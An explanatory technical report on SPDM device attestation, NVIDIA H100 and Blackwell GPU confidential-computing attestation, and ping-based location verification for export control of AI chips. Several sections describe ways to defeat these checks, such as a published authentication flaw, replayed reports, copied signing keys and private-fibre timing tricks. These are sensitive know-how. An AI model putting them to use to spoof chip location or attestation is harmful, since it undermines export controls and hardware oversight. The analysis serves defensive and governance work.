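# SPDM and GPU Attestation in Compute Governance

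## What is SPDM, and how does a device prove its identity and firmware with it?

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard that lets one piece of computer hardware check the identity and firmware of another. DMTF (formerly the Distributed Management Task Force), an association of technology companies, publishes it as DSP0274. Contributors to the current version include engineers from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google, Dell and IBM. NVIDIA uses SPDM in its H100 and later data-centre GPUs, and several proposals for governing AI hardware would build on the same checks to learn where AI chips are and how their owners use them. Whether the checks can help establish a chip's location or use depends on what each step of an SPDM exchange proves.

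SPDM helps a server check that its components are genuine and running the expected firmware. Network cards, disks and GPUs each start from their own firmware, low-level code that the operating system often cannot inspect. The server can request a card's model number and firmware version, but a counterfeit card, or a genuine one with altered firmware, can return the same text as an unaltered genuine card. The server needs a reply that only the real component, running the expected firmware, could produce. Such a reply is called an attestation, a signed statement of the device's identity and state that another party, the verifier, can check.

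### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so a hash can identify a whole firmware image. The device creates a digital signature with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the device signed the data and that nobody has changed it since.

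A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Certificates form a chain in which the maker's root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the certificate of the device. A verifier who trusts the root authority can check each signature down to the device's certificate. The verifier also puts a nonce, a fresh random number, into each request to stop a device from reusing an old reply. All of this depends on the root of trust, the hardware and keys that a verifier must trust because nothing beneath them can check them. In a chip, this usually includes the private key that the maker installs at manufacture and the first code that runs at power-on.

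### Versions of the standard

DMTF released a first draft of SPDM in May 2019 (Firmware Security, *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec*, 2019). Version 1.0, released later that year, covered identity and firmware measurement. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists the later additions. Version 1.1 (2020) added encrypted sessions and a way for the device to authenticate the party querying it. Version 1.2 (2021) let a device issue further certificates from its own, and version 1.3 (2023) added event notices and support for several keys per device.

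SPDM 1.4, released in May 2025, adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the signature and key-exchange methods in common use. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures, and ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys. The version has no hybrid option, so two devices must settle on either a traditional or a post-quantum algorithm for each task and cannot run both together to guard against a flaw in one.

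Version 1.4.0 was the newest that DMTF listed at the end of 2025, and still the newest that DMTF's *libspdm*, the reference implementation, followed in mid-2026. In December 2025, DMTF (2025) released a companion specification that lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use protected functions. In February 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the family of documents as ISO/IEC 25706, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

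### Opening the exchange

In SPDM, a Requester sends requests and a Responder, usually the device being checked, replies. The Requester can check the replies itself or pass them to a separate verifier.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) fixes the order of the opening messages. The Requester first sends GET_VERSION to ask which versions of SPDM the device supports. It then sends GET_CAPABILITIES, and the device returns a list of its functions, including whether it can report measurements and whether it can sign them (some devices can report measurements but not sign them). Finally, the two sides use NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS to agree on a hash function, a signature scheme and so on. None of these messages is signed, so the Requester cannot rely on them yet. An attacker on the connection could have edited them, perhaps to push both sides onto a weaker algorithm.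 SPDM detects such edits later, because both sides keep a transcript of the messages in order and the device's later signatures cover it.

The Requester next starts checking the device's identity. It sends GET_DIGESTS, and the device replies with a hash of each certificate chain it holds. If the Requester has already stored a chain with the same hash, it can skip the download. Otherwise it sends GET_CERTIFICATE, receives the chain, and checks each signature up to a root it already trusts. A valid chain shows that the maker certified a device with this public key, but the component on the other end may not be that device, because certificates are public and anyone can send a copy.

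The specification allows more than one kind of certificate chain. In the simplest, the last certificate holds the public half of the device identity key, and the device signs everything with that key. In the "alias" model, the identity key signs a certificate for a second key that the device generates, and the second key (or one further down the chain) signs the reports. The device may mix a hash of its firmware into the derivation of the second key, so that altered firmware results in a different key and certificate.

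DMTF leaves it to manufacturers to create identity keys, but strongly recommends a unique key for every device. It also recommends that the certificate in a device's main slot expire at the end of the year 9999. In practice, a chip's identity therefore does not expire, and a manufacturer that wants to withdraw it needs a way to revoke it.

### Proving possession of the key

To find out whether the device really holds the private key, the Requester sends CHALLENGE with a 32-byte nonce. The device replies with CHALLENGE_AUTH, which contains a hash of its certificate chain, a random number of its own, a summary hash of its measurements if the Requester asked for one, and a signature. Writing ‖ for "joined end to end", sk for the device's private key and pk for the public key in its certificate, the check runs as follows:

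```
M  = VCA ‖ digests and certificates ‖ CHALLENGE ‖ CHALLENGE_AUTH (without σ)

Device:     σ = Sign(sk, label, M1)
Requester:  accept only if Verify(pk, σ, label, M2) succeeds
```

VCA stands for the version, capabilities and algorithms messages. M1 is the transcript M as the device recorded it, and M2 is the same transcript as the Requester recorded it. If someone altered any message in transit, including the unsigned negotiation at the start, M1 and M2 differ and the signature check fails. The label contains the protocol version, the signer's role and the signature's purpose, so a signature made for one purpose cannot be used for another.

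If the check succeeds, the Requester can conclude that a holder of the certified private key produced the reply after the Requester sent the nonce, and that both sides have the same record of the messages they exchanged. The reply doesn't cover firmware unless the Requester asked for the summary hash, and even then it gives only a single value for many items.

### Reading the measurements

The GET_MEASUREMENTS request retrieves details of the device's firmware and configuration. The device returns each measurement, usually a hash but sometimes the raw data, in a numbered block. A block can describe the permanent boot code, the changeable firmware, hardware or firmware settings, or a security version number. One optional block reports the device's mode, including whether invasive debugging is active now or has been active at any time since the device left manufacturing. Invasive debugging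 can expose or change keys and firmware, and DMTF advises against trusting a device while such debugging is active.

The Requester can ask for a single block or for all of them, and it can ask for a signature. Signing takes time on a small chip, so the specification allows several unsigned requests followed by one signed request that covers the lot. The signed log is:

```
L = VCA ‖ request 1 ‖ response 1 ‖ ... ‖ request n (with nonce) ‖ response n (without σ)
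```

The device signs L, and the Requester verifies the signature against its own copy. If any other kind of SPDM message comes between the measurement messages, both sides restart the log, and the final signature no longer covers the earlier measurements. A careful Requester therefore doesn't use any measurement until it has verified the signature.

A valid signature shows that the measurements came from the device. To interpret them, the verifier needs reference values, which are the maker's signed list of acceptable measurements. SPDM does not supply these values, and it leaves the verifier to decide what to do about a mismatch.

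The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurement can be older. Some devices cannot take fresh measurements on request and report this in their capabilities. A Requester that needs current values from such a device has to reset it first.

### A replayed report

Suppose last Monday a verifier sent a GPU the nonce N_old. The GPU was running approved firmware with hash h and returned a valid signed report, R_old. During the week, somebody installed altered firmware. This Monday the verifier sends a new 32-byte nonce, N_new, and receives R_old again. Assume the negotiation messages are the same in both weeks.

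```
Signed last week:       L_old = VCA ‖ GET_MEASUREMENTS(N_old) ‖ R_old (without σ_old)
Rebuilt this week:      L_new = VCA ‖ GET_MEASUREMENTS(N_new) ‖ R_old (without σ_old)

Certificate chain:      valid
h in reference values:  yes
Verify(pk, σ_old, "measurements", L_new):  FAILS
```

The certificate is genuine and the hash belongs to approved firmware, but the signature check fails because the device signed a log containing N_old, while the verifier rebuilds the log from the request it has just sent. The verifier could not have found the fault by reading the report, because the measurement response includes a random number the device chose but does not repeat the Requester's nonce.

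The replay would work only if the verifier picked the same nonce twice. Each nonce is random and has 2^256 possible values, so an attacker with a billion (about 2^30) recorded reports would have a chance of roughly 2^30 / 2^256 = 2^-226 that the next nonce matched one of them.

First, the party that wants the assurance must choose the nonce, because a middleman who chooses it can collect reports in advance. Second, the altered firmware must not be able to use the signing key freely. Otherwise, instead of replaying last week's report, it could put the old hash h in a new response and sign it together with N_new. The SPDM messages cannot prevent this, so the root of trust must either keep the key out of reach of changeable firmware or, as the alias model permits, make the key depend on that firmware.

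### Setting up a secret session

A device may also need to exchange private data with the computer. KEY_EXCHANGE starts an encrypted session, most often by the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Both know a large prime p and a base g. The Requester picks a secret number a, the device picks a secret number b, and each sends only the result of a calculation:

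```
Requester sends   A = g^a mod p
Device sends      B = g^b mod p
Shared secret     s = B^a mod p = A^b mod p = g^(ab) mod p
```

With toy numbers, let p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3. The Requester sends A = 5^4 mod 23 = 4, and the device sends B = 5^3 mod 23 = 10. Both then compute s = 18, the Requester as 10^4 mod 23 and the device as 4^3 mod 23. Real sessions use primes of 2,048 bits or more, or the equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve. At those sizes, an eavesdropper who sees A and B has no practical way to find s.

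On its own, this exchange would protect the data from eavesdroppers but wouldn't show who is at the other end, so an impostor in the middle could agree on a separate secret with each side. To prevent this, the device signs its reply, KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP. The signature covers the negotiation, a hash of the certificate chain and both public values, A and B. A valid signature shows the Requester that B came from the certified device, and DMTF accepts this as an alternative to CHALLENGE for proving identity.

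Both sides then put s through a key-derivation function (HKDF) to get the working keys:

```
handshake secret = HKDF-Extract(salt0, s)
salt1            = HKDF-Expand(handshake secret, "derived")
master secret    = HKDF-Extract(salt1, 0)
```

The two sides derive keys for the rest of the set-up from the handshake secret, and keys for the data from the master secret, with separate keys for each direction. Hashes of the transcript go into these derivations, so the keys do not match if the two sides have different transcripts. The Requester then sends FINISH, which contains a keyed hash (HMAC) of the transcript that only someone with the right keys could compute. If the device has requested mutual authentication, the Requester also includes its own signature. The device replies with FINISH_RSP, and encrypted traffic begins.

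With ML-KEM, the post-quantum option, the Requester sends a temporary public key. The device uses that key to wrap a random secret, which the Requester then unwraps. The derivation proceeds as before.

By default, the device must end a session once an update changes its measured firmware or settings. The Requester can set a flag that lets the device decide instead, so a session can continue after the firmware has changed.

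### The pre-shared-key alternative

For small devices that cannot handle public-key signatures or certificates, SPDM offers a mode in which both sides already hold the same secret key, perhaps from the factory. DMTF recommends a key of at least 256 bits. The Requester sends PSK_EXCHANGE with a nonce or a counter that never repeats. Both sides derive session keys from the shared key, and the device returns a keyed hash of the conversation. If the device contributed to the session keys, the Requester then sends its own keyed hash in PSK_FINISH. Each hash shows the recipient that the sender knows the shared key.

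A keyed hash is weaker evidence than a signature in one respect, because anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone who holds the secret can check a keyed hash, and they could have computed it themselves. The pre-shared-key exchange also does not show that the holder of the shared key is the one who signed an earlier reply. DMTF therefore tells Requesters not to open a pre-shared-key session after receiving signed replies unless something else links the key holder to the signer.

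### Two formal analyses

Complex protocols often contain mistakes that are hard to spot, and three researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany have looked for them in SPDM with Tamarin, a program that searches for mathematical proofs about protocols. The user specifies the protocol's rules, the property it should have and the attacker's powers, and Tamarin returns a proof, a counterexample or sometimes no result. In their first analysis, in 2023, the researchers split SPDM 1.2 into four models because the whole protocol was too large to handle. The security properties they tested held in each model.

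The follow-up, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024), put all the modes into one model with 71 rules and 42 lemmas (statements for the program to check). The attacker in the model could read, block and insert any message on the network. Mutual authentication failed in the pre-shared-key mode, although the researchers had expected the combined protocol to be secure and the proof to be the hard part. An attacker with no keys could get a device to accept it as an authenticated partner. The attack also worked on DMTF's reference implementation, and the vulnerability received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

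The attack meant that a device could not be sure who was talking to it. It did not forge the device's signature or measurements, which a verifier of chips would mostly depend on. The flaw was still serious for any device that opens protected functions to an authenticated partner.

With a small fix, the device must now confirm that the session began in the same key-exchange mode before accepting the closing message of a handshake. Cremers and colleagues added this rule to their model and proved device authentication, the integrity of measurements, mutual authentication in every mode and the secrecy of the handshake keys. DMTF added the fix to both the standard and its reference code, and version 1.4 of the standard includes it.

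The proof is strong evidence that the design of SPDM 1.2 is sound. It assumes perfect cryptography, so it does not cover badly built chips or leaked keys, and it does not cover the additions in versions 1.3 and 1.4. The researchers also warned that the standard says too little about vendor-defined requests, and that a poorly designed one could undo most of the guarantees.

### What a valid exchange leaves unproved

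Even when every check passes, the verifier has only the measurements the manufacturer chose to provide. SPDM reserves a few measurement block numbers for specific purposes and lets the manufacturer decide what goes in the rest, so firmware that no block covers can change without affecting the report.

A matching hash shows that the device reports the same code that the maker put on its list, but that code may still contain mistakes. For example, DMTF's reference code contained the pre-shared-key flaw from version 1.0.0 (December 2021) to version 2.3.1 (January 2023). A device built on that code could have sent a correctly signed measurement that matched the maker's reference values and still been open to the attack. Until the researchers reported the flaw, a verifier had no reason to stop accepting that firmware.

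## How does an NVIDIA H100 prove that it is genuine and correctly configured?

An H100 signs its SPDM measurements with a key that NVIDIA has certified. Software outside the GPU then checks the signature and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values. NVIDIA built this for customers who run sensitive work on GPUs in other companies' data centres. These customers can already use a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the host's software and administrators, but that protection does not extend to the GPU. The GPU needs data and code unencrypted in its own memory, and both reach it over PCIe, a connection whose traffic the data centre's operator can read and alter. The operator could also assign the virtual machine a GPU with altered firmware, or a genuine one with its protections switched off. The virtual machine therefore has to check the GPU and agree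 on encryption keys with it before sending it anything secret.

The GPU's protection depends in turn on the CPU. NVIDIA's driver keeps its copy of the keys inside the virtual machine, so an operator who could read that machine's memory could decrypt the traffic. The design therefore requires a CPU that isolates virtual machines from the host, using Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP or Arm's CCA, according to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). This isolation can fail. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, cites a dozen papers on security flaws in the Intel and AMD versions.

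The operator sets the GPU's confidential mode to off, on or a developer setting. The developer setting keeps the encryption but re-enables performance counters, from which an attacker might infer what the GPU is doing. A change takes effect only after a reset, during which firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall against the host.

### Starting the internal processors

The H100 contains several small processors with their own firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip and communicates with the driver, the secure processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts incoming commands and data, and the copy engines move data in and out. In secure boot, each stage verifies NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. An NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues gives the order as FSP, GSP, SEC2. Some boards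 have a separate security chip that comes before all three. On those boards, both that chip and the FSP's permanent boot code check the FSP's firmware.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver in two parts. The driver places both in unprotected memory and sends the FSP the first part's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies that part into the GPU, verifies its signature and lets it run. The first part then copies in and verifies the second, a resource manager that controls the GPU from then on. If the operator alters either part in memory, the signature check fails and the GSP does not start.

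### The session and its keys

The driver opens an SPDM session before the resource manager starts. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, it does so because the CPU encrypts every later boot command under that session. The driver acts as the Requester, and the Responder runs on the GSP.

In NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module* (2024), part of the driver's open source code, the driver sends the three opening messages, fetches the GPU's certificates and starts a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It accepts only P-384 elliptic curve signatures and key exchange, SHA-384 hashes and AES-256-GCM encryption. It does not allow pre-shared-key sessions, the mode in which Cremers and colleagues found their attack.

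The driver does not check whether the certificates lead back to NVIDIA. Its checking function accepts any chain, and according to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for this check. At this point the driver has established a shared secret with a device that holds the private key for the certificates it sent, but an impostor could make its own key and certificates. The virtual machine should therefore not send the device any confidential data until the verifier has checked the chain.

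The driver reads a master secret out of the session, which it can do only once, and both sides derive the working keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them:

| Processor | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| Secure processor | Work from user programs (2), work from kernel drivers (2), memory wiping (2) | 6 |
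| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 kinds of software (user programs and kernel drivers) | 32 |

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared buffer that the host can also see. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it. If the driver shuts down, it destroys the session keys, and the GPU does not accept a new session until a reset has wiped it. Nertney tells developers to keep the driver loaded even when the GPU is idle.

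### From certificates to the READY state

Attestation begins with a chain of five certificates, in which each key signs the certificate to its right:

```
Root → Model → Provisioner → Device Identity → Attestation
```

The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier replaces the supplied root certificate with its own stored copy, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It checks the signatures and queries NVIDIA's online status service (OCSP) to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

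NVIDIA burns a different device identity key into the fuses of each H100. According to Nertney, it destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in SPDM's alias model, and uses this key to sign the report. The verifier compares the firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report.

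Next, the verifier sends a 32-byte nonce and receives the signed report. Error messages in NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* show that the verifier looks for its nonce in an SPDM GET_MEASUREMENTS request within the report, then parses the response, whose measurement blocks must follow DMTF's format. The report is therefore a copy of one SPDM measurement exchange, including the request, with the GPU's signature.

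NVIDIA's white paper and attestation guides for the H100 do not name an SPDM version. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, also from NVIDIA, gives version 1.1 for NVIDIA network adapters and a switch chip, but the GPUs may use a different version.

If the verifier cannot fetch a report, NVIDIA advises the user to make sure confidential mode is on. A policy that depended on these reports would therefore have to get owners to keep the mode on.

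The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash, and a separate block that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses these versions to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks each file's signature and certificate chain, then compares the reference values with the report. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to the READY state and run programs on it.

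The name of NVIDIA's "driver" measurements is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself. Because the driver holds the session keys, a malicious version could leak them, so a separate attestation from the CPU has to cover the driver and the rest of the virtual machine's software.

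### A pass and a mismatch

Two GitHub users have posted results from real H100s. *Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py* (clauverjat, 2024) contains the log of a successful check. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP* (lripoll96, 2026) reports a failure on a confidential virtual machine that used Intel TDX on Google Cloud.

| Check | clauverjat, August 2024 | lripoll96, March 2026 |
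|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain and revocation | Passed | Passed |
| Firmware identifier | Matched | Matched |
| Nonce | Matched | Matched |
| Report signature | Valid | Valid |
| Signatures on both reference files | Valid | Valid |
| Measurements | All matched | Record 9 differed |
| Overall result | Passed | Failed |

If the check passes, the verifier learns that an NVIDIA GPU produced the report in response to the nonce, and that the GPU's measured firmware and settings match NVIDIA's values for those versions.

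The failure shows that the GPU is genuine and the report is new, but one firmware measurement does not match NVIDIA's reference value. The reference value for record 9 began with 4b3ed0f8, and the GPU returned a value beginning with c80a9b62. The same two values had appeared in a failure in February. Both failures followed a reboot of the virtual machine, and only a full stop and restart from Google's console fixed the problem. lripoll96 asked NVIDIA what record 9 covers, because the reference files give the records only generic, numbered names. The mismatch does not show which component changed or whether anyone attacked it. The result's field for the GPU's debug state was also empty, which lripoll96 attributed to a known fault in NVIDIA's software.

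At least one cause of mismatches is harmless. To keep some GPUs in service, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which changes the chip's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the repair, so attestation fails. If a mismatch persists in production mode with supported software, NVIDIA generally advises customers to stop using the system and find a replacement. That is sensible for a customer with secrets to protect, but an inspector who treated every mismatch as tampering would wrongly accuse people whose GPUs NVIDIA had repaired.

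### Local and remote verification

A customer can run NVIDIA's open-source verifier inside the virtual machine. The verifier performs the checks locally, using reference values and revocation data it downloads from NVIDIA. The customer can read the verifier's code and see which records differ from the reference values. Anyone else who relies on the result has to trust the virtual machine that produced it.

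The alternative is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* labels "Most Secure". The customer's software sends the report, certificates and nonce to NRAS. The service makes the same checks and returns a signed, time-limited token that anyone with NVIDIA's public key can check. An outside party then has to trust NVIDIA's service instead of the virtual machine's verifier. Nertney also describes a policy step in which the verifier's operator can accept a report despite known mismatches, so anyone relying on a token needs to know which policy applied.

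The service remembers each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same nonce for the same GPU, but only if that request reaches the server that handled the first one. A party that wants a current result should therefore still choose its own fresh nonce. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA offers local checks against stored data, but these can miss a recent revocation. Another company's service may still rely on NVIDIA's. For example, Intel's Trust Authority service checks the CPU's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS.

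### What rests on NVIDIA alone

Under either method, NVIDIA controls the root certificate, the reference values and the revocation data. It also writes the firmware, most of which outsiders cannot read. If NVIDIA's signing keys leaked, or a government compelled the company to use them, someone could certify a fake GPU or approve malicious firmware, and the verifier would accept either.

Outside researchers have confirmed part of the design. Gu and colleagues used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They modified NVIDIA's open driver to record its exchanges with the GPU and extracted the reports and certificate chains. They also tested the firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control-register space from the host, four bytes at a time. Turning on confidential mode reduced the share of reads that returned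 non-zero values from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. The researchers could not find out what those fields do and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

Their tests showed that the GPU and driver encrypted the contents of commands but left queue positions and sequence numbers readable in the shared buffer. An attacker on the host could follow which commands were active and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. The signals that report the end of a memory wipe were also unprotected. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. They could not test how CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, protects a customer's data and programs, because the relevant software is closed-source. The security company Census Labs also tested an H100 with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The main attestation steps worked, but the company could not independently verify the firmware they depend on.

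It is uncertain which processor on the chip signs the report. SEC2 does according to NVIDIA's patents, but the FSP does according to a 2023 NVIDIA talk. Gu and colleagues think this does not matter for security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware, but an analyst trying to work out which firmware flaw would let an attacker forge reports needs to know which processor can use the signing key.

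### Attacks that NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA designed confidential mode to withstand a hostile operator who controls the host's software and can tap its connections. Nertney says the design covers software attacks, cryptographic attacks, replayed data, rollback to older software and "basic physical attacks". A basic physical attack might use an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records the traffic between them.

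The white paper excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". One such physical attack, according to Gu and colleagues, is opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory. The H100 leaves its main memory unencrypted because NVIDIA considers memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers. An owner with a good laboratory and plenty of time might therefore read that memory, or perhaps extract the identity key, and NVIDIA has not promised to prevent either.

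### Changes with Blackwell

According to a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, SPDM on NVIDIA's GPUs began as a proof of concept in the Ampere generation, and Hopper, the H100's generation, was the first to use it in earnest. For verifying a single GPU of the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same workflow, software and result fields as for Hopper.

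NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a multi-GPU mode on Hopper that attests the GPUs together with the NVSwitch chips that connect them, and checks that the connections match the expected layout. On Blackwell's HGX B200 and B300 systems, up to eight GPUs can work together in confidential mode and encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

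### The cost in performance

Owners are more likely to leave confidential mode on if it slows their work only a little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. They ran each job twice on the same GPUs and disks, once with confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off. With MiniMax-M2.7, a language model with 229 billion parameters, throughput fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs ran 10 to 13% slower, because the GPUs had to encrypt much more traffic between them.

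These figures come from carefully configured software. A standard, unpatched set-up on one GPU lost 35 to 39%, because confidential mode made the scheduling software wait at each step for newly generated text to come back from the GPU. Separately, each step in which the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. In a synthetic test of 181 such steps, confidential mode made the sequence 2.41 times slower. When Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, bundled the steps into one submission, it took only 1.04 times as long. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

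NVIDIA found a somewhat larger slowdown on its newer B300s, using Intel TDX and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Attestation itself usually happens once, at start-up, and does not delay later requests.

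## Can attestation show where a chip is?

Neither SPDM nor NVIDIA's attestation report gives a location that a verifier could trust. A chip could sign coordinates as one of its measurements, but an H100 cannot determine its own position, so the coordinates would have to come from another source. If the owner's software supplied them, the signature would show only that the GPU had received them.

The gap matters most for export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain, because researchers extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The researcher Erich Grunewald told the AI news site Transformer that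 smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, 2025).

A GPS receiver would not reliably show where a chip is. Satellite signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. An owner can also fake the signals for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Internet addresses are also unreliable, because an owner can route traffic through a computer in another country.

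### Timing a signed reply

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends a chip a fresh nonce and times the reply. The chip signs a reply that depends on the nonce, and the signature shows which chip replied. The elapsed time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

Let T be the round-trip time, s the time the chip spends preparing and signing its reply, and v the speed of the signal. The chip's distance d from the server then satisfies:

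```
d ≤ v × (T − s) / 2

For T − s = 10 ms:
  Optical fibre (200 km per ms):   200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km
  Speed of light (300 km per ms):  300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km
```

The 1,500 km limit holds whatever equipment the owner has. The 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal travels through glass fibre. An owner could exceed it by using a chain of microwave links, which carry signals at almost the speed of light.

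Ordinary internet traffic is slower than either figure suggests, because cables take detours and routers hold data in queues. An unsigned technical proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would therefore have the landmarks first time signals between one another to work out how far a signal normally travels in a given time. This gives tighter limits on the chip's distance, but they hold only if the owner uses a normal connection. For example, if a 10 ms reply normally comes from within 600 km, a chip on a direct private cable could reply in the same time from 1,000 km away. IAPS warned of this attack using dark fibre, which is cable already in the ground that nobody else is using.

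Signing time causes a similar problem. Each millisecond that the verifier cannot account for adds 100 km to the limit at fibre speed, or 150 km at light speed. If the verifier allows 50 ms for signing and the owner gets the signature in 30 ms, the spare 20 ms could hide another 2,000 km of fibre. Deducting nothing for signing would be safe, but it would add 5,000 km to the limit for a chip that needed 50 ms. A useful scheme needs a signing time that is short and hardly varies.

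The verifier cannot avoid this by timing the server's CPU instead. According to the unsigned proposal, most GPUs cannot run the exchange, so a CPU has to handle it for them. If the CPU could answer the timed requests alone, the owner could leave it near the landmark and move the GPU to another continent. The CPU must therefore only pass on replies that the GPU has signed, and it must not have a copy of the GPU's key.

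### Combining several landmarks

A single landmark can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle, which may cover several countries. A second landmark narrows the area. For example, with signing time already deducted:

```
Landmarks A and B are 1,500 km apart.

Reply to A in 10 ms:  at most 1,000 km from A
Reply to B in 8 ms:   at most 800 km from B,
                      so at least 1,500 − 800 = 700 km from A
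```

The chip must be between 700 and 1,000 km from A, in the area where the two circles overlap. More landmarks in other directions shrink that area.

An owner can delay a reply but cannot send it before the nonce arrives. If the owner delays the reply to B by 5 ms, the limit from B grows from 800 to 1,300 km, and the chip could now be as little as 200 km from A. The chip is still inside this larger area, so delay can't make a chip in a restricted country look close to a landmark elsewhere. This holds only if the verifier treats each time as a maximum distance. If it took 13 ms to mean "about 1,300 km away", the owner could shift the estimated position by choosing a different delay for each landmark.

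Congestion also makes a chip look farther away, so each landmark takes many readings (typically 20, in the proposal) and keeps the fastest. The proposal calls for repeating the whole check over hours or days before flagging a chip, and for placing more landmarks near borders. The Taiwan Strait, for example, is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so an unexplained delay of 1.3 ms is long enough for a signal to cross it by fibre and return.

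### Accuracy and the H100 demonstration

IAPS estimated the precision of timing methods at 10 to 1,000 km. The unsigned proposal cites two studies of internet timing. One located machines in Europe to within 100 km, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 nodes. The other achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. That precision would be enough to tell most countries apart, although the time a GPU takes to sign would add error.

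Transformer reported a successful demonstration of the method on H100s, using servers on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs on Google's computers. It did not name the people who ran the demonstration or give round-trip times, signing times or errors in distance. The report is some evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange and that landmarks can run on rented computers, but it does not show how precisely the method could locate an H100.

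A chip also has to be switched on and connected to reply to a ping. Pings therefore reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges, and this is when smugglers usually divert them. A chip that doesn't reply hasn't necessarily been smuggled. The owner may have switched it off, put it behind a firewall that blocks the requests, or installed it in a data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet. A regulator would need a register of chips and their expected locations to notice that one had stopped replying, and someone would then have to check in person.

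### Copied keys and GPU fingerprints

The scheme assumes that only the genuine chip can sign with its key. If an owner copied the key, a cheap computer beside the landmark could sign the replies while the real GPU ran in another country. The certificate, nonce, signature and timing would all pass verification. The attack is much weaker if the attacker can use the key only through the genuine chip, because each request must still travel to the chip and back.

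A sophisticated physical attack might extract the key, and NVIDIA does not promise to stop such attacks. The owner would have to repeat the attack on every chip, which could make it unprofitable for a small smuggler, but a government that wanted thousands of chips might pay for it.

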